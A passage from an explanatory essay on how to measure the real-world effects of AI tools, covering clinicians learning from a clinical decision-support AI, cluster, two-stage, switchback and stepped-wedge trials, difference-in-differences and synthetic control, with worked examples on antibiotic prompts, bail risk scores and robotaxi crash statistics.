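Some of the fall in red alerts could have come from changes to the tool. During the first month, Penda kept adjusting AI Consult's prompts and alert thresholds to reduce unnecessary alerts, which could have made red alerts less frequent even if clinicians had learned nothing. Penda had a good way to check for this, because it also ran AI Consult silently for the clinicians without access, and the adjustments would have reduced their silent alerts too. Some of the learning may also have been about paperwork, since missing vital signs triggered a red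 alert.

Coaching contributed as well. In the first month, clinicians acted on few of the red alerts. Penda then appointed colleagues to promote the tool, told clinicians how they ranked against their peers and gave them weekly coaching. The benefit grew after that. A study of only the first month at Penda would have understated the later benefit, whereas in Kentucky the early response was larger than the later one.

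Penda assigned the tool to clinicians rather than to visits, so what clinicians learned stayed mostly in the AI group, and the comparison includes this learning in the tool's benefit. If every clinician had instead used the tool in half of their visits, by the end their unassisted visits would also have had initial problems 35% of the time instead of 45%. Both groups of visits would have improved, so the difference between them would have left out this learning.

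Clinicians in the control group could still have learned from the AI in other ways. The two groups worked side by side and could talk about cases. Penda had also introduced an earlier version of AI Consult in February 2024, and clinicians had used it in about 60% of visits. If the control clinicians had already learned from that version, the 2025 study understates the AI's total benefit to Penda.

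A randomised trial of almost the same tool followed within days. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025, again randomising clinicians. Expert reviewers found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the records of clinicians who had the tool. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher).

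Agweyu and colleagues expect any contamination to have made AI Consult look less effective, because control clinicians could pick up good habits from colleagues. A setup error also briefly gave some control clinicians access to the tool. Their reasoning is sound for clinicians who had never used AI Consult. But the trial began on April 22, four days after the earlier rollout ended, so any control clinicians who had used the tool during the rollout would have brought that experience with them. It could have given them better habits, or made them less careful once the tool was no longer checking their work.

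Contamination probably isn't the main reason the trial didn't find a clear benefit. Treatment failed for only 196 patients in total, too few to measure a modest effect precisely.

### The same benefit under skill loss and under learning

Suppose doctors at a clinic make a serious error in 10% of visits before they have an AI. The clinic then uses an AI in a randomly chosen half of its visits, and doctors make a serious error in 8% of those. Compared with having no AI, the true benefit is 20 serious errors avoided per 1,000 assisted visits.

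The clinic's measurement depends on how the doctors' unassisted work changes. Suppose their error rate without the AI rises to 11% if they lose skill and falls to 9% if they learn.

| | Errors without AI | Errors with AI | Apparent benefit per 1,000 assisted visits | True benefit per 1,000 assisted visits | Errors avoided per 1,000 visits of both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill loss | 11% | 8% | 30 | 20 | 5 |
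| No change | 10% | 8% | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Learning | 9% | 8% | 10 | 20 | 15 |

The comparison overstates the benefit by half when doctors lose skill and understates it by half when they learn. It also ranks the three cases in reverse, so the AI looks best where doctors lose skill and patients gain the least, and worst where doctors learn and patients gain the most. If skill loss raised the unassisted error rate to 12%, the clinic would be no safer than before, but the AI would still appear to cut errors by a third.

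If the clinic used the AI in every visit, it would avoid 20 errors per 1,000 visits in all three cases. Changes in the doctors' own skill would matter only when the system was down. Doctors who had lost skill would then make errors in 11% of visits, and those who had learned would make them in 9%.

The example keeps the error rate with the AI at 8% throughout. This favours the AI if doctors lose skill, because doctors who check less carefully may also miss the AI's mistakes. If skill loss explains the Polish results, it affected the assisted procedures too, because doctors there found fewer adenomas with the AI than they had before it was introduced.

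## Randomising groups instead of individual cases

In the clinic example at the end of the last section, the comparison failed because the same doctors handled visits with and without the AI. A network of clinics could avoid this by using the AI for every visit at some clinics and for none at the others. Doctors without the AI could not learn from it or come to depend on it, so the comparison would show its true benefit.

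A trial that randomises groups instead of individual cases is called a cluster-randomised trial. Each group should be large enough to contain the people who affect one another. If cases are linked only by a judge's own habits, evaluators can randomise judges. If doctors pick up habits from colleagues, evaluators need to randomise whole hospitals. For robotaxis, the group could be a zone of a city.

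If a trial treats either every case in a group or none, it measures the overall effect of going from no use to full use. It can't separate that effect into direct and spillover parts, because no group contains both treated and untreated cases.

### Assigning a deployment level first

A two-stage design solves this. Evaluators randomly assign each group a deployment level, such as 25% or 75%, and then randomly choose that share of the group's units for treatment. Hudgens and Halloran defined the direct, spillover, total and overall effects for this design.

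Suppose half of the clinics in a large network use an AI in 25% of their visits and the other half use it in 75%. The table gives invented rates of serious errors per 1,000 visits, averaged over the clinics at each level.

| | Clinics at 25% | Clinics at 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Visits without the AI | 100 | 92 |
| Visits with the AI | 80 | 76 |
| All visits | 95 | 80 |

Each effect is a difference between two numbers in the table:

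- Direct effect: 100 − 80 = 20 at the lower level, and 92 − 76 = 16 at the higher one
- Spillover effect: 100 − 92 = 8
- Total effect: 100 − 76 = 24
- Overall effect: 95 − 80 = 15

Doctors in this example learn from the AI, so their unassisted visits improve as they use it more. This shrinks the direct effect from 20 to 16 even though patients are better off. Extending the AI to another half of the visits prevents 15 errors per 1,000 visits, but an analyst with data only from the clinics at 25% would expect it to prevent 10 (0.5 × 20).

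The example has no clinics at 0%, so it can't show the effect of the whole rollout. Most trials should include some untreated groups for this reason. They also need a level between 0% and 100% to measure spillover onto untreated cases. Sarah Baird and colleagues (2018) showed that varying the deployment levels more makes a trial better at measuring spillover but gives it less power to detect the average effect of treatment.

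### What the design assumes

Two-stage trials usually assume that effects stay within each group and that only the share of treated units matters, the same two assumptions that come with using a deployment level. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*, a two-stage trial in Honduran villages, makes both. The first assumption, which *Designs for Vaccine Studies* calls partial interference, is plausible for clinics in distant towns but less so for two courts that share lawyers.

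The averages in the clinic table don't depend on the second assumption, because the clinics chose visits at random. But the usual margins of error do depend on it, and so does applying the results to a clinic that saves the AI for its hardest cases.

### Job-search help in France

*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) used a two-stage randomised trial in France to test whether helping some people find work takes jobs from others. The government paid private agencies to give intensive job-search help to graduates under 30 who had been out of work for at least six months. The researchers sorted 235 local employment areas into 47 sets of five similar areas. Within each set, they randomly assigned one area to offer the help to 0% of eligible people, and the others to offer it to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. They then randomly chose which eligible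 people in each area would be offered the help.

The main analysis covers 11,806 people who had no job at the start. Eight months later, those offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than people in the same areas without an offer. An ordinary trial would have reported this difference as the benefit. But the people without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than people in areas where nobody got an offer. Compared with people in those areas, the offer improved a person's chances by only about 0.4 points. *Job Placement and Displacement*, a summary from the research network J-PAL, reports that these two groups were almost equally likely to find long-term work.

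Taken at face value, these estimates mean that offering the programme to half of an area's eligible people slightly reduced the share of all eligible people there who had stable jobs (0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 2.1, or about −0.9 percentage points). That is hard to believe of a programme that helps people look for work. The displacement estimate is uncertain and significant only at the 10% level. One would also expect displacement to grow with the share of people who got an offer. Crépon and colleagues couldn't show that it did, and they suggest that the trial may have lacked the power to detect this.

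In slides from earlier in 2012, Crépon and colleagues calculated that the programme had led to about twice as many jobs as it had taken from other people. By December, they considered the net number of jobs negligible compared with the programme's cost. The later paper also took account of young job seekers who weren't eligible for the programme, which probably explains part of the change.

The survey didn't include those ineligible people, so nobody could measure the effect on them directly. They may have borne much of the displacement, since they competed for many of the same jobs. An evaluation of robotaxis would have a similar gap if it recorded only crashes near the robotaxis.

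Crépon and colleagues also assumed that areas didn't affect one another. In support, they note that only 17% of eligible young people who found a job had to move for it. The results also held when they left out the region around Lille, where treated and untreated areas border each other. If some displacement crossed the borders, the true effect on other job seekers was larger than the estimate.

### The cost in precision

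The French trial measured the direct effect much more clearly than displacement. This is typical of two-stage designs, because direct effects come from comparisons within groups, while spillover and overall effects come from comparisons between groups that differ for many reasons.

The intra-group correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variation in outcomes that comes from differences between groups. For example, if judges require cash bail in 25% of cases on average and the ICC is 0.05, individual judges' rates typically differ from that average by about 10 percentage points.

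Because cases from the same judge resemble each other, each additional case adds less information than a case from a new judge would. With m cases per group, the variance of a comparison between groups increases by a factor known as the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

For 20 judges with 100 cases each and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. The 2,000 cases therefore provide about as much information as 336 independent cases.

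| Judges | Cases per judge | Total cases | Design effect | Equivalent independent cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 5.95 | 336 |
| 20 | 200 | 4,000 | 10.95 | 365 |
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 3.45 | 580 |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 5.95 | 672 |

Doubling the number of judges doubles the information, but having each judge hear twice as many cases barely helps. However many cases they hear, 20 judges cannot provide more information than 400 independent cases (20 ÷ 0.05).

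This can make randomising judges the worse choice. With 2,000 cases and a cash bail rate of 25%, a trial that randomises cases has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, while one that randomises 20 judges has a margin of about 9. In the Dane County trial, the bias from showing one judge half of the scores would be about 2 points on the assumptions used earlier. An estimate that is off by 2 points on average, with a margin of 4, will usually be closer to the truth than an unbiased one with a margin of 9. With 100 cases per judge, the judge-level trial would need roughly 80 or 90 judges to do better. Fewer would be needed if adaptation is stronger or if judges differ less from one another.

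### Antibiotic prompts in 59 hospitals

The INSPIRE trials show how to get a fairly precise answer from a moderate number of groups. They tested a decision tool in hospitals owned by HCA Healthcare, a large American chain. Doctors often treat pneumonia with extended-spectrum antibiotics, which also work against resistant bacteria, although few patients need them. When a doctor ordered one, the tool estimated the patient's risk of a resistant infection from more than 50 variables, including medical history and the hospital's infection rates. If the risk was below 10%, a prompt recommended a standard antibiotic, and the doctor could switch with one click or ignore the advice.

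*Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia* (Gohil, Septimus and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 59 hospitals and 96,451 patients. The researchers paired hospitals that had similar patients and prescribing habits, then randomised within the pairs, so that 29 hospitals got the prompts and 30 did not. They treated hospitals that shared clinicians as a single unit. They collected data for 18 months before the prompts began, so they could compare each hospital's prescribing before and after.

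Use of the extended-spectrum drugs fell from 614 to 429 days of therapy per 1,000 patient-days in the hospitals with prompts, and from 633 to 615 in the control hospitals. The reduction relative to the control hospitals was 28% (95% confidence interval 22% to 34%). Transfers to intensive care and the length of hospital stays didn't change significantly.

Most of this reduction seems to have happened before a prompt could appear. Doctors who saw a prompt switched the antibiotic for only 591 of 4,718 patients (12.5%). But doctors in the hospitals with prompts initially chose an extended-spectrum drug for 26.1% of all their pneumonia patients, compared with 35.5% in the control hospitals.

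If the researchers had randomised patients within each hospital, the same doctors would presumably have changed their first choices for patients in both groups. The comparison might then have measured little more than the effect of the 591 switches, which affected 2.6% of patients in the hospitals with prompts. It would have missed most of the 9-point difference in first choices.

The prompts may not account for all of that difference, because the hospitals that used them also got extra education and feedback on their prescribing. Gohil and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of these from the effect of the prompts. They think the prompts played a prominent role because prescribing changed quickly, and education usually takes longer to work.

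The four INSPIRE trials each covered a different infection. Gohil, Avery and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients With Cancer Hospitalized With Infection*, report that the trials included 580,446 patients in total, with 92 hospitals in each of the two later trials. They looked separately at cancer patients, for whom doctors might be less willing to accept such advice, and found reductions of 17% to 27% across the four infections.

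Few healthcare researchers have used two-level designs to test decision tools, and Raji and Liu cite INSPIRE, earlier work by Gohil and colleagues, as an exception. But INSPIRE only compared hospitals that had the prompts with hospitals that didn't. It measured the effect of full use well, but it can't show how using the prompts for half of a hospital's patients would affect the other half.

### Groups without clean borders

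HCA's researchers could treat hospitals that shared doctors as a single group. City traffic can't be grouped this way, because drivers cross every boundary an evaluator might draw. *Methods for Assessing Spillover in Network-Based Studies of HIV/AIDS Prevention* describes the same difficulty with social networks. If each person is affected by their own nearest contacts, these sets of contacts overlap, so a two-stage design may not be feasible.

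Peter Aronow and Cyrus Samii developed a method for such cases based on an exposure mapping, a rule that assigns each unit to one of a few exposure categories, based on the full list of who got the treatment. For robotaxis, the units could be small squares of a city map. The rule might classify each square by whether robotaxis operate in it and whether they operate in any of the four squares next to it.

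The evaluator then calculates each square's probability of ending up in each category and gives more weight to squares that were unlikely to end up in theirs. Suppose a separate coin flip decides whether robotaxis may operate in each square. A square in the middle of the city is unexposed only if it and its four neighbours are all assigned no robotaxis, a probability of 1 in 32. A square in the corner of the map has only two neighbours, so the probability is 1 in 8. Without weights, the unexposed group would over-represent the edge of the city, where crash rates are probably different. The evaluator therefore gives an unexposed central square four times the weight of an unexposed corner square.

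With so few unexposed squares, the estimate would be very imprecise. Randomising larger zones leaves more squares unexposed. If each zone is five squares by five, nine of its 25 squares touch no other zone, so they are unexposed whenever their own zone has no robotaxis. Across all 25 squares, the average chance of being unexposed rises from about 3% to 32%. But a map of 400 squares contains only 16 zones of this size, so the design effect becomes a serious problem again.

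Online platforms face the same trade-off. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (Su and Yan, 2026) describes how LinkedIn tests how changes to its feed affect people who write posts. The company groups each writer with the readers who see most of that writer's posts, then randomises the groups. With an earlier method, about 30% of connections still linked a writer in one arm of the experiment to a reader in the other.

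Simply dropping the worst-affected writers removed 85% of all writers but lowered the share of crossing connections only from 30.0% to 28.7%. Su and Yan got the share below 10% by removing a few writers at a time and reassigning their readers to the writers who remained.

Contact between the treated and control groups makes them more alike. If a share c of each group's contacts belong to the other arm, and the effect is proportional to exposure, the experiment measures only a fraction 1 − 2c of the true spillover. That is 40% when c is 0.3 and 80% when c is 0.1. Evaluators could estimate c for city zones from data on where people drive, but it would probably be high, since most city trips pass through several neighbourhoods.

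An exposure mapping is also only as accurate as its rule for deciding which units are exposed. If drivers get used to robotaxis downtown and then drive differently everywhere, squares that the rule classifies as unexposed are contaminated too.

### When staff can't keep up

Units can also affect each other by competing for the same staff. Many decision tools only produce alerts, which someone must then act on. *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions* (Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues, 2024) studies trials where treated people share a limited service. One example is Keheala, a programme in Kenya that reminds tuberculosis patients to take their medicine and has a person contact those who stop confirming that they have taken it.

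In their model, people stop taking their medicine at rate λ and start again on their own at rate τ. A staff member who is free to help raises the rate of starting again by pμ, where μ is how quickly staff handle cases and p is how often their help works. If staff were always available, the share of people off their medicine at any time would be:

r = λ / (λ + τ + pμ)

A trial with N treated people therefore needs about rN staff, plus some spare capacity for busy days. Once N exceeds what the staff can handle, people have to wait and the average benefit falls.

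For example, let λ and τ both be 0.1 per day and pμ be 0.3, so that r is 0.2. Twenty staff can then support about 100 patients. Ignoring random variation in the queue, the treated patients spend 20% of their time off their medicine, compared with 50% in the control group, for a benefit of 30 percentage points. If the trial enrols 200 treated patients with the same staff, the benefit falls to 15 points, and with 400 it falls to 7.5 points.

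Enrolling more patients in a trial with fixed staff can make an effect harder to detect, although larger samples normally make it easier. If the treated group grows from 100 to 200 patients and the control group also doubles, the noise falls by about 30% but the effect halves. Boutilier and colleagues show that power in such trials first rises and then falls as enrolment grows.

Such a trial could make a good programme look ineffective. Boutilier and colleagues cite a trial of support for heart attack survivors that found no effect on whether they took their medicine. A later analysis found that patients who got help quickly were more likely to start taking it again. Those patients may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that more staff would have changed the result.

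Limited capacity is a particular problem for two-stage trials, which vary how many people get the treatment. If a hospital tests a tool on 25% of patients and then on 75% with the same nurses, the benefit per patient may fall because the nurses are too busy, even if they trust the tool as much as before. Evaluators could mistake this for alert fatigue. Boutilier and colleagues recommend that trials report how quickly people got the service, which would help distinguish the two causes. If a full rollout would have the same staff shortage, the lower benefit is the right one to plan for.

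### A two-stage trial across courts

A state that wanted to know whether to show judges a risk score could run a two-stage trial in, say, 90 courts. It would randomise whole courts, because judges in the same building talk to each other and appear before the same lawyers. Thirty courts would have no scores, 30 would show them in a random half of cases, and 30 would show them in every case. Evaluators could then make three comparisons that the Dane County trial couldn't:

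- All cases in the full-use courts against all cases in the courts without scores, for the overall effect of full use
- Cases without a score in the half-use courts against cases in the courts that never have scores, to see whether judges decide differently after using the score in other cases
- Cases with a score in the half-use courts against cases in the full-use courts, to see whether judges follow the score more or less when they always have it

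The last comparison would test Raji and Liu's models directly. Agreement with the score's recommendations should be higher in the full-use courts if judges follow the score more as they get used to it, and lower if too many high-risk predictions wear them out.

With 300 cases per court and an ICC of 0.05, the margin of error for the overall effect on cash bail would be about 5 percentage points, even though the trial covers 27,000 cases. Data from the year before would help, as they did in INSPIRE. If a court's underlying bail rate has a correlation of 0.8 from one year to the next, adjusting for the earlier rate would reduce the margin to about 3.3 points. That is precise enough to detect a large change in judges' decisions, but probably not the effect on crime, since the earlier calculation for Dane County suggested that following every recommendation would reduce new crime by only about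 0.6 points.

The trial would also miss effects that cross between courts. Defence lawyers and prosecutors often work in more than one court, and could bring arguments they learned from the scores into courts that don't use them. Courts that agree to take part may also be unusually open to the score. In INSPIRE, 79 of the 138 eligible hospitals declined.

Even a clear result wouldn't show what caused it. If bail decisions changed in the full-use courts, the judges might have learned from the score, or the lawyers might have changed their arguments. A year may also be too short to see whether an effect lasts. A one-year trial of Kentucky's bail recommendations would probably have ended while the effect was still large, and few states would agree to keep 30 courts without scores for five years.

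## Measuring the effect of a rollout on a whole city or institution

When evaluators cannot form the separate groups that a two-stage trial needs, they can treat the whole city or hospital as a single unit and compare it with itself at another time, with other places, or both. These comparisons can include the system's effects on people who never use it. They are hard to interpret, however, because people take time to adapt and cities change from year to year for many other reasons.

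### Switching the system on and off

In a switchback trial, evaluators randomly choose the periods when a whole city or hospital uses the system. The estimator is simple:

Estimated effect = average outcome in "on" periods − average outcome in "off" periods

Delivery and ride-hailing companies use these trials to test changes to prices or dispatching, which affect everyone in a local market at once. The estimate is right if each period's outcome depends only on whether the system is on in that period. Carryover breaks this assumption, because people bring habits from one period into the next. The Polish colonoscopy centres alternated similarly, and their doctors may have been less attentive on days without the AI because they had it on other days.

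In *Design-Aware Variance Reduction for Switchback Experiments*, Pankratev (2026) simulated how much carryover can distort the results. The basic simulation has 200 areas that switch at random every hour for a day, and a true effect of +20 on an outcome where more is better. With carryover, each hour's outcome also depends on the three hours before it, weighted 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

Let τ be the true effect and ρ the strength of the carryover. If the system goes off after three hours on, the next hour still shows an effect of 0.6ρτ. If it comes on after three hours off, the next hour falls short of the full effect by the same amount. Under random switching, about half of the earlier hours differ from the current one, so the "on" hours lose 0.3ρτ on average and the "off" hours gain 0.3ρτ. The expected estimate is therefore τ(1 − 0.6ρ).

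By this formula, the estimate should be 8 when ρ is 1 and −16 when ρ is 3. Pankratev's simulated estimates were a little lower, at about 6 in the first case and between −18 and −20 in the second. With strong carryover, a helpful system would appear in a trial to be as harmful as it is actually helpful.

Pankratev chose these strengths for illustration. At the strongest, where ρ is 3, an hour just after the system is switched off is better than an hour with it on. Ordinary habits seem unlikely to cause this, but a system that disrupts people's work at first and helps later could produce something similar. Pankratev cites a study of ride-hailing experiments in which 68% of 890 estimated effects changed sign as the treatment went on.

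Spillover between areas was less harmful in the simulations. An area with the system off received part of the benefit from whichever of its two most similar areas had it on. At the highest level of spillover tested, the estimate fell from 20 to about 12.

Using more precise statistical methods can make carryover more likely to produce a misleading result. Analysts often use predictions of each outcome to remove noise, and in the simulations without interference this raised the chance of detecting the effect from 13% to as much as 45%. But under the strongest carryover, the most precise method produced a statistically significant effect in the wrong direction 38% of the time, compared with 11% for the simple difference.

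If people readjust within a few days, evaluators can switch the AI on and off less often and discard the first days after each change. A hospital that switched weekly and dropped three days each time would lose three-sevenths of its data but might remove most of the carryover. This doesn't work for lasting changes, because a doctor who has learned something from the AI still knows it a week later. Similarly, a judge whose trust depends on how often the score has appeared over the years will respond the same way whether the score is switched on and off daily or monthly.

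### Introducing the system in stages

In a stepped-wedge trial, all groups start without the system, then adopt it in a random order and keep it. Hospitals may accept this design more readily than one with a permanent control group, because every hospital eventually gets the system.

The usual analysis fits this model to the outcome Y of group i in period t:

Y = αᵢ + λₜ + β × Dᵢₜ + error

Here αᵢ is the group's usual level, λₜ is whatever affects every group in that period, Dᵢₜ is 1 once the group has the system, and β is the estimated effect. The model uses the same β for a group's first month with the system as for its tenth, but the effect is unlikely to stay constant if people adapt.

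Suppose two clinics each start with 100 serious errors per period. An AI prevents 10 errors in the first period a clinic uses it and 20 in the second, because clinicians learn to use it better.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A (AI from period 2) | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| Clinic B (AI from period 3) | 100 | 100 | 90 |

When clinic A gets the AI, its errors fall by 10 and clinic B's stay the same, so the estimated effect is 10. When clinic B gets it later, errors fall by 10 there and by another 10 in clinic A, so the estimated effect is zero. The model averages the two estimates and gives β as 5 errors prevented, although the AI always prevented at least 10 in a clinic that had it.

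The bias reverses if the effect fades. If the AI prevented 20 errors in a clinic's first period and 10 in the second, the model would estimate 25, more than the AI prevented in either period. Kentucky's bail recommendations lost much of their effect over a few years, so an estimate from a staged rollout there could have exceeded even their initial effect.

The remedy is to compare each clinic only with those that don't have the AI yet, and to estimate the effect separately for each length of use. That gives the correct estimate of 10 for clinic A's first period. But it can't measure the later benefit of 20, because by period 3 every clinic has the AI. A stepped-wedge trial is therefore weakest at measuring long-term adaptation, unless some groups wait a long time to get the AI.

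Anticipation is another problem, because staff usually know when their turn is coming. If clinic B trained its clinicians early and its errors fell to 95 in period 2, the AI's first effect in clinic A would look like a reduction of 5 instead of 10.

Waymo has also introduced its robotaxis city by city. This gives researchers some variation in timing to work with, but Waymo chose the cities and their order, so the dates may be related to how traffic in each city was already changing.

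### Comparing the change with other cities

Difference-in-differences doesn't require a random order. For a city rollout, the estimator is:

Estimated effect = (after − before, with the system) − (after − before, without it)

This comparison gives the effect on the whole city only if people do not react before the launch, the launch does not affect the comparison cities, and crashes in both groups had been following the same trend. People's behaviour can break the first two assumptions.

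In the earlier city, robotaxis reduce yearly crashes from 4,000 to 3,936. Crashes in a similar city without robotaxis should stay at 4,000, so comparing the two gives the correct estimate of 64 crashes avoided. But if the second city's drivers also become 1% safer because of the robotaxis, perhaps because many commute to the first city, crashes there fall to 3,960 and the estimate drops to 24. Anticipation could have the opposite effect. If a test fleet unsettled drivers in the first city in the year before the launch and raised its crashes to 4,020, the estimate would rise to 84.

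If such effects fade with distance, evaluators can measure them by sorting areas into rings around the service zone. Celli and colleagues give the model:

Y = αᵢ + λₜ + β(Dᵢ × Pₜ) + Σ δᵣ(Rᵢᵣ × Pₜ) + error

Pₜ is 1 after the launch, Dᵢ marks areas inside the zone and Rᵢᵣ marks areas in ring r. The model compares the zone (β) and each ring (δᵣ) with the areas beyond the last ring. Evaluators therefore still need some unaffected areas and have to know which ones they are.

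Celli and colleagues simulated what happens when evaluators misjudge how far a policy's effects spread. They applied a policy to 200 of 3,109 American counties, with effects that spread to every county bordering a treated one. They then estimated its effect as a researcher would who assumed that it reached only counties whose centres were within 30 km. This assumption left 89% of the affected untreated counties in the control group. The policy's true average effect across all counties was 0.77, but the estimates averaged 0.36 with the 30 km limit and about 0.65 with a 60 km limit.

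### Forecasting what would have happened

Evaluators can use forecasting to estimate a rollout's overall effect even if every place has been affected. They fit a model to data from before the launch, predict what would have happened without the system, and subtract the prediction from what did happen. Celli and colleagues compare this approach with difference-in-differences. Applying the same method to untreated places shows how much they changed too. Forecasting can't separate the direct effect from the spillover among treated places, because the pre-launch data contain no examples of either.

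In the county simulations, forecasts were nearly unbiased, but individual estimates were typically off by about 0.55 to 0.63. Difference-in-differences with the poor 30 km rule was biased, but it was off by about 0.41 almost every time, so it was usually closer to the truth in these simulations.

The forecasts were probably so imprecise because the simulation included shocks that hit every county in the same year. The choice between the two methods depends mainly on how to treat such shocks. When crashes fall everywhere at once, an evaluator who uses difference-in-differences assumes they would have fallen without the system, while one who uses a forecast attributes the whole fall to it. A recession or a change in fuel prices could easily affect crashes more than a small robotaxi fleet.

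The police protection in Buenos Aires shows how much this choice can matter. Celli and colleagues estimated its effect on car theft in the first two full months, using data on 876 city blocks, of which 37 had guards. These are the results for August 1994:

| | Number of blocks | Change in thefts per block, difference-in-differences | Change in thefts per block, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded | 37 | −0.035 | −0.049 |
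| One block away | 161 | −0.085 | −0.035 |
| Two blocks away | 226 | +0.023 | +0.064 |
| Further away | 452 | Assumed to be zero | +0.041 |
| All blocks | 876 | −0.011 | +0.029 |

Both methods suggest that theft fell on guarded blocks, though neither August estimate is statistically significant. For the neighbourhoods as a whole, difference-in-differences shows no clear change, while the forecast shows a significant increase, which Celli and colleagues interpret as thieves moving to blocks further away.

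Displacement can't explain most of that increase. Multiplying each forecast effect by the number of blocks gives about 7 thefts prevented on or next to guarded blocks and about 33 extra thefts elsewhere. Thieves who moved could account for perhaps 7 of the 33. Celli and colleagues mention that the city may have taken police away from other blocks to guard the protected ones. But car theft may also have been rising that winter, which a forecast based on data from April to July could easily miss. The forecast result is a good reason to distrust the distant blocks as a control group, but it is much weaker evidence that the guards increased theft.

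### Building a comparison city from several others

When only one city has the system, no single other city may be a good match. Synthetic control combines several. Evaluators choose weights that are zero or more and add up to 1, so that the weighted average of the other cities follows the treated city as closely as possible before the launch. Afterwards, the estimate for each year is:

Estimated effect = outcome in the treated city − Σ wⱼ × outcome in city j

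A well-known application is to Proposition 99, California's 1988 tobacco-control initiative. A weighted average of other states' cigarette sales closely matched California's until 1988, and then California's sales fell well below it. To see whether chance could explain the gap, researchers calculated the same gap for each of the 38 other states as if that state had passed the law, and California's was extreme by comparison.

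The synthetic control method assumes that the weighted mix of comparison cities would have kept matching the treated city without the policy, and that the policy didn't affect the comparison cities. If it did affect some of them, the error is the weighted average of those effects. Suppose a city with a weight of one half has 40 fewer crashes because its drivers reacted to robotaxis elsewhere. The synthetic city then has 20 fewer crashes, and an effect of 64 crashes avoided looks like 44. The best matches for San Francisco may also be the large, dense cities where robotaxi companies test or launch next, so the most useful comparison cities could be the first to be affected.

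Even uncontaminated comparison cities may not yield a single estimate of the benefit. *Graph-Regularized Synthetic Control for Stable Counterfactual Estimation under Donor Redundancy* shows that when many of the available places resemble one another, different sets of weights can fit the earlier data equally well. Suppose two sets of weights each produce a synthetic city that matches the real one at 4,000 crashes a year before the launch, but afterward one synthetic city has 3,980 crashes and the other has 4,060. If the real city has 3,936, the estimated benefit is 44 crashes with the first and 124 with the second. The paper proposes giving similar places similar weights, which makes the estimate more stable but can bias it if the measure of similarity is wrong.

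### How many years of crash data it would take

All of these designs have to distinguish the effect of robotaxis from the ordinary variation in a city's crash count. In the example city, that means detecting a drop of 64 crashes in a yearly total of 4,000.

For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect has to be about 2.8 times its standard error, a rule Pankratev also uses. If evaluators compare n city-years before the launch with n after it, they need:

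n = (variance of a yearly total before + variance after) ÷ (effect ÷ 2.8)²

If yearly totals vary only by chance, the variance of each is about equal to the total. The number of city-years of data needed both before and after the rollout is then (4,000 + 3,936) ÷ (64 ÷ 2.8)², or about 15. Three cities with five years of data from each period would be enough.

Real totals also change with the weather, the economy, road works and the way police record crashes. If these typically move a city's total by 5% a year, or 200 crashes, they add 200² = 40,000 to each variance and raise the requirement to about 170 city-years on each side.

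| Yearly change in the city's crashes | City-years on each side, chance only | City-years on each side, with a 5% yearly swing |
|---|---|---|
| 640 fewer (robotaxis drive 20% of miles) | Less than 1 | 2 |
| 64 fewer (2% of miles) | 15 | 170 |
| 25 fewer (2% of miles, human driving 1% worse) | 100 | 1,100 |
| 6 fewer (0.2% of miles) | 1,500 | 17,000 |

The 2 city-years in the first row would be about 3 in practice, because evaluators would also have to estimate the size of the yearly swing from very little data.

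These figures assume that each city's swings are independent. If a recession reduces driving everywhere, adding more robotaxi cities doesn't average out the effect. Comparison cities can remove a shared swing, but they add swings of their own. With as many comparison cities as robotaxi cities, the figures in the 2% row roughly double, to 30 or 340 city-years on each side for each group.

Detecting a change in human driving would be harder still. If human drivers got 1% worse, there would be 39 more crashes a year. Even if evaluators knew the fleet's own contribution exactly, they would need about 40 city-years on each side to detect that increase if crash counts varied only by chance, and about 450 with the 5% swing.

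Switchback trials reduce this problem because whatever raises or lowers crashes in a given year mostly affects "on" and "off" weeks alike. In the best case, the requirement for the 64-crash effect would fall from 170 city-years on each side back to about 15. That would still mean ten cities alternating for three years, with no robotaxi service half of the time. Few operators or passengers would accept this, and carryover from one period to the next could still bias the result.

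A more practical way to gain precision is to study only the streets where robotaxis are common. Suppose all the robotaxi miles are in a central district that has a tenth of the city's traffic and crashes. Robotaxis then drive 20% of the miles there, and preventing 64 crashes reduces the district's total from 400 to 336. Evaluators would need only about 3 years of data on each side of the rollout if the district's crash total varies by 5% from year to year, or 7 or 8 years if it varies by 10%, as it might in so small an area. But the study would miss any effect outside the district. If drivers in the rest of the city became 1% worse, they would have 36 extra crashes, which would offset more than half of the benefit.

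### What city totals can show now

Citywide totals can't confirm or refute the benefit Waymo calculates from its crash rates. In the areas IIHS studied, Waymo's driverless cars drove only about 0.02% as many miles as people did. Waymo has grown a lot since the study's data ended, but even at ten times that share it would prevent about 6 crashes a year in a city with 4,000. An effect that small would not show up in citywide totals, so the flat injury totals that critics cite in San Francisco don't refute the benefit.

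City totals can still rule out a large increase in crashes. With five years of data on each side of the launch, an analyst has a good chance of detecting a change of about 370 crashes a year, or 9%, in a single city whose total swings by 5% a year. If robotaxis made human drivers 10% more dangerous throughout a city, an analyst with good comparison cities would probably notice. But nobody would detect the 1.6% increase in danger that is enough to cancel the benefit of a fleet driving 2% of the miles.

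The effect of robotaxis on a whole city's safety is still too small to measure, but that will change if fleets grow. If robotaxis drove 20% of a city's miles, a few years of data would be enough to detect a benefit of the size Waymo reports. By then, most large cities may have robotaxis, and evaluators could struggle to find comparison cities without them. The best time to choose those cities and start collecting comparable records from them is now.

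### A British law that asks for the overall effect

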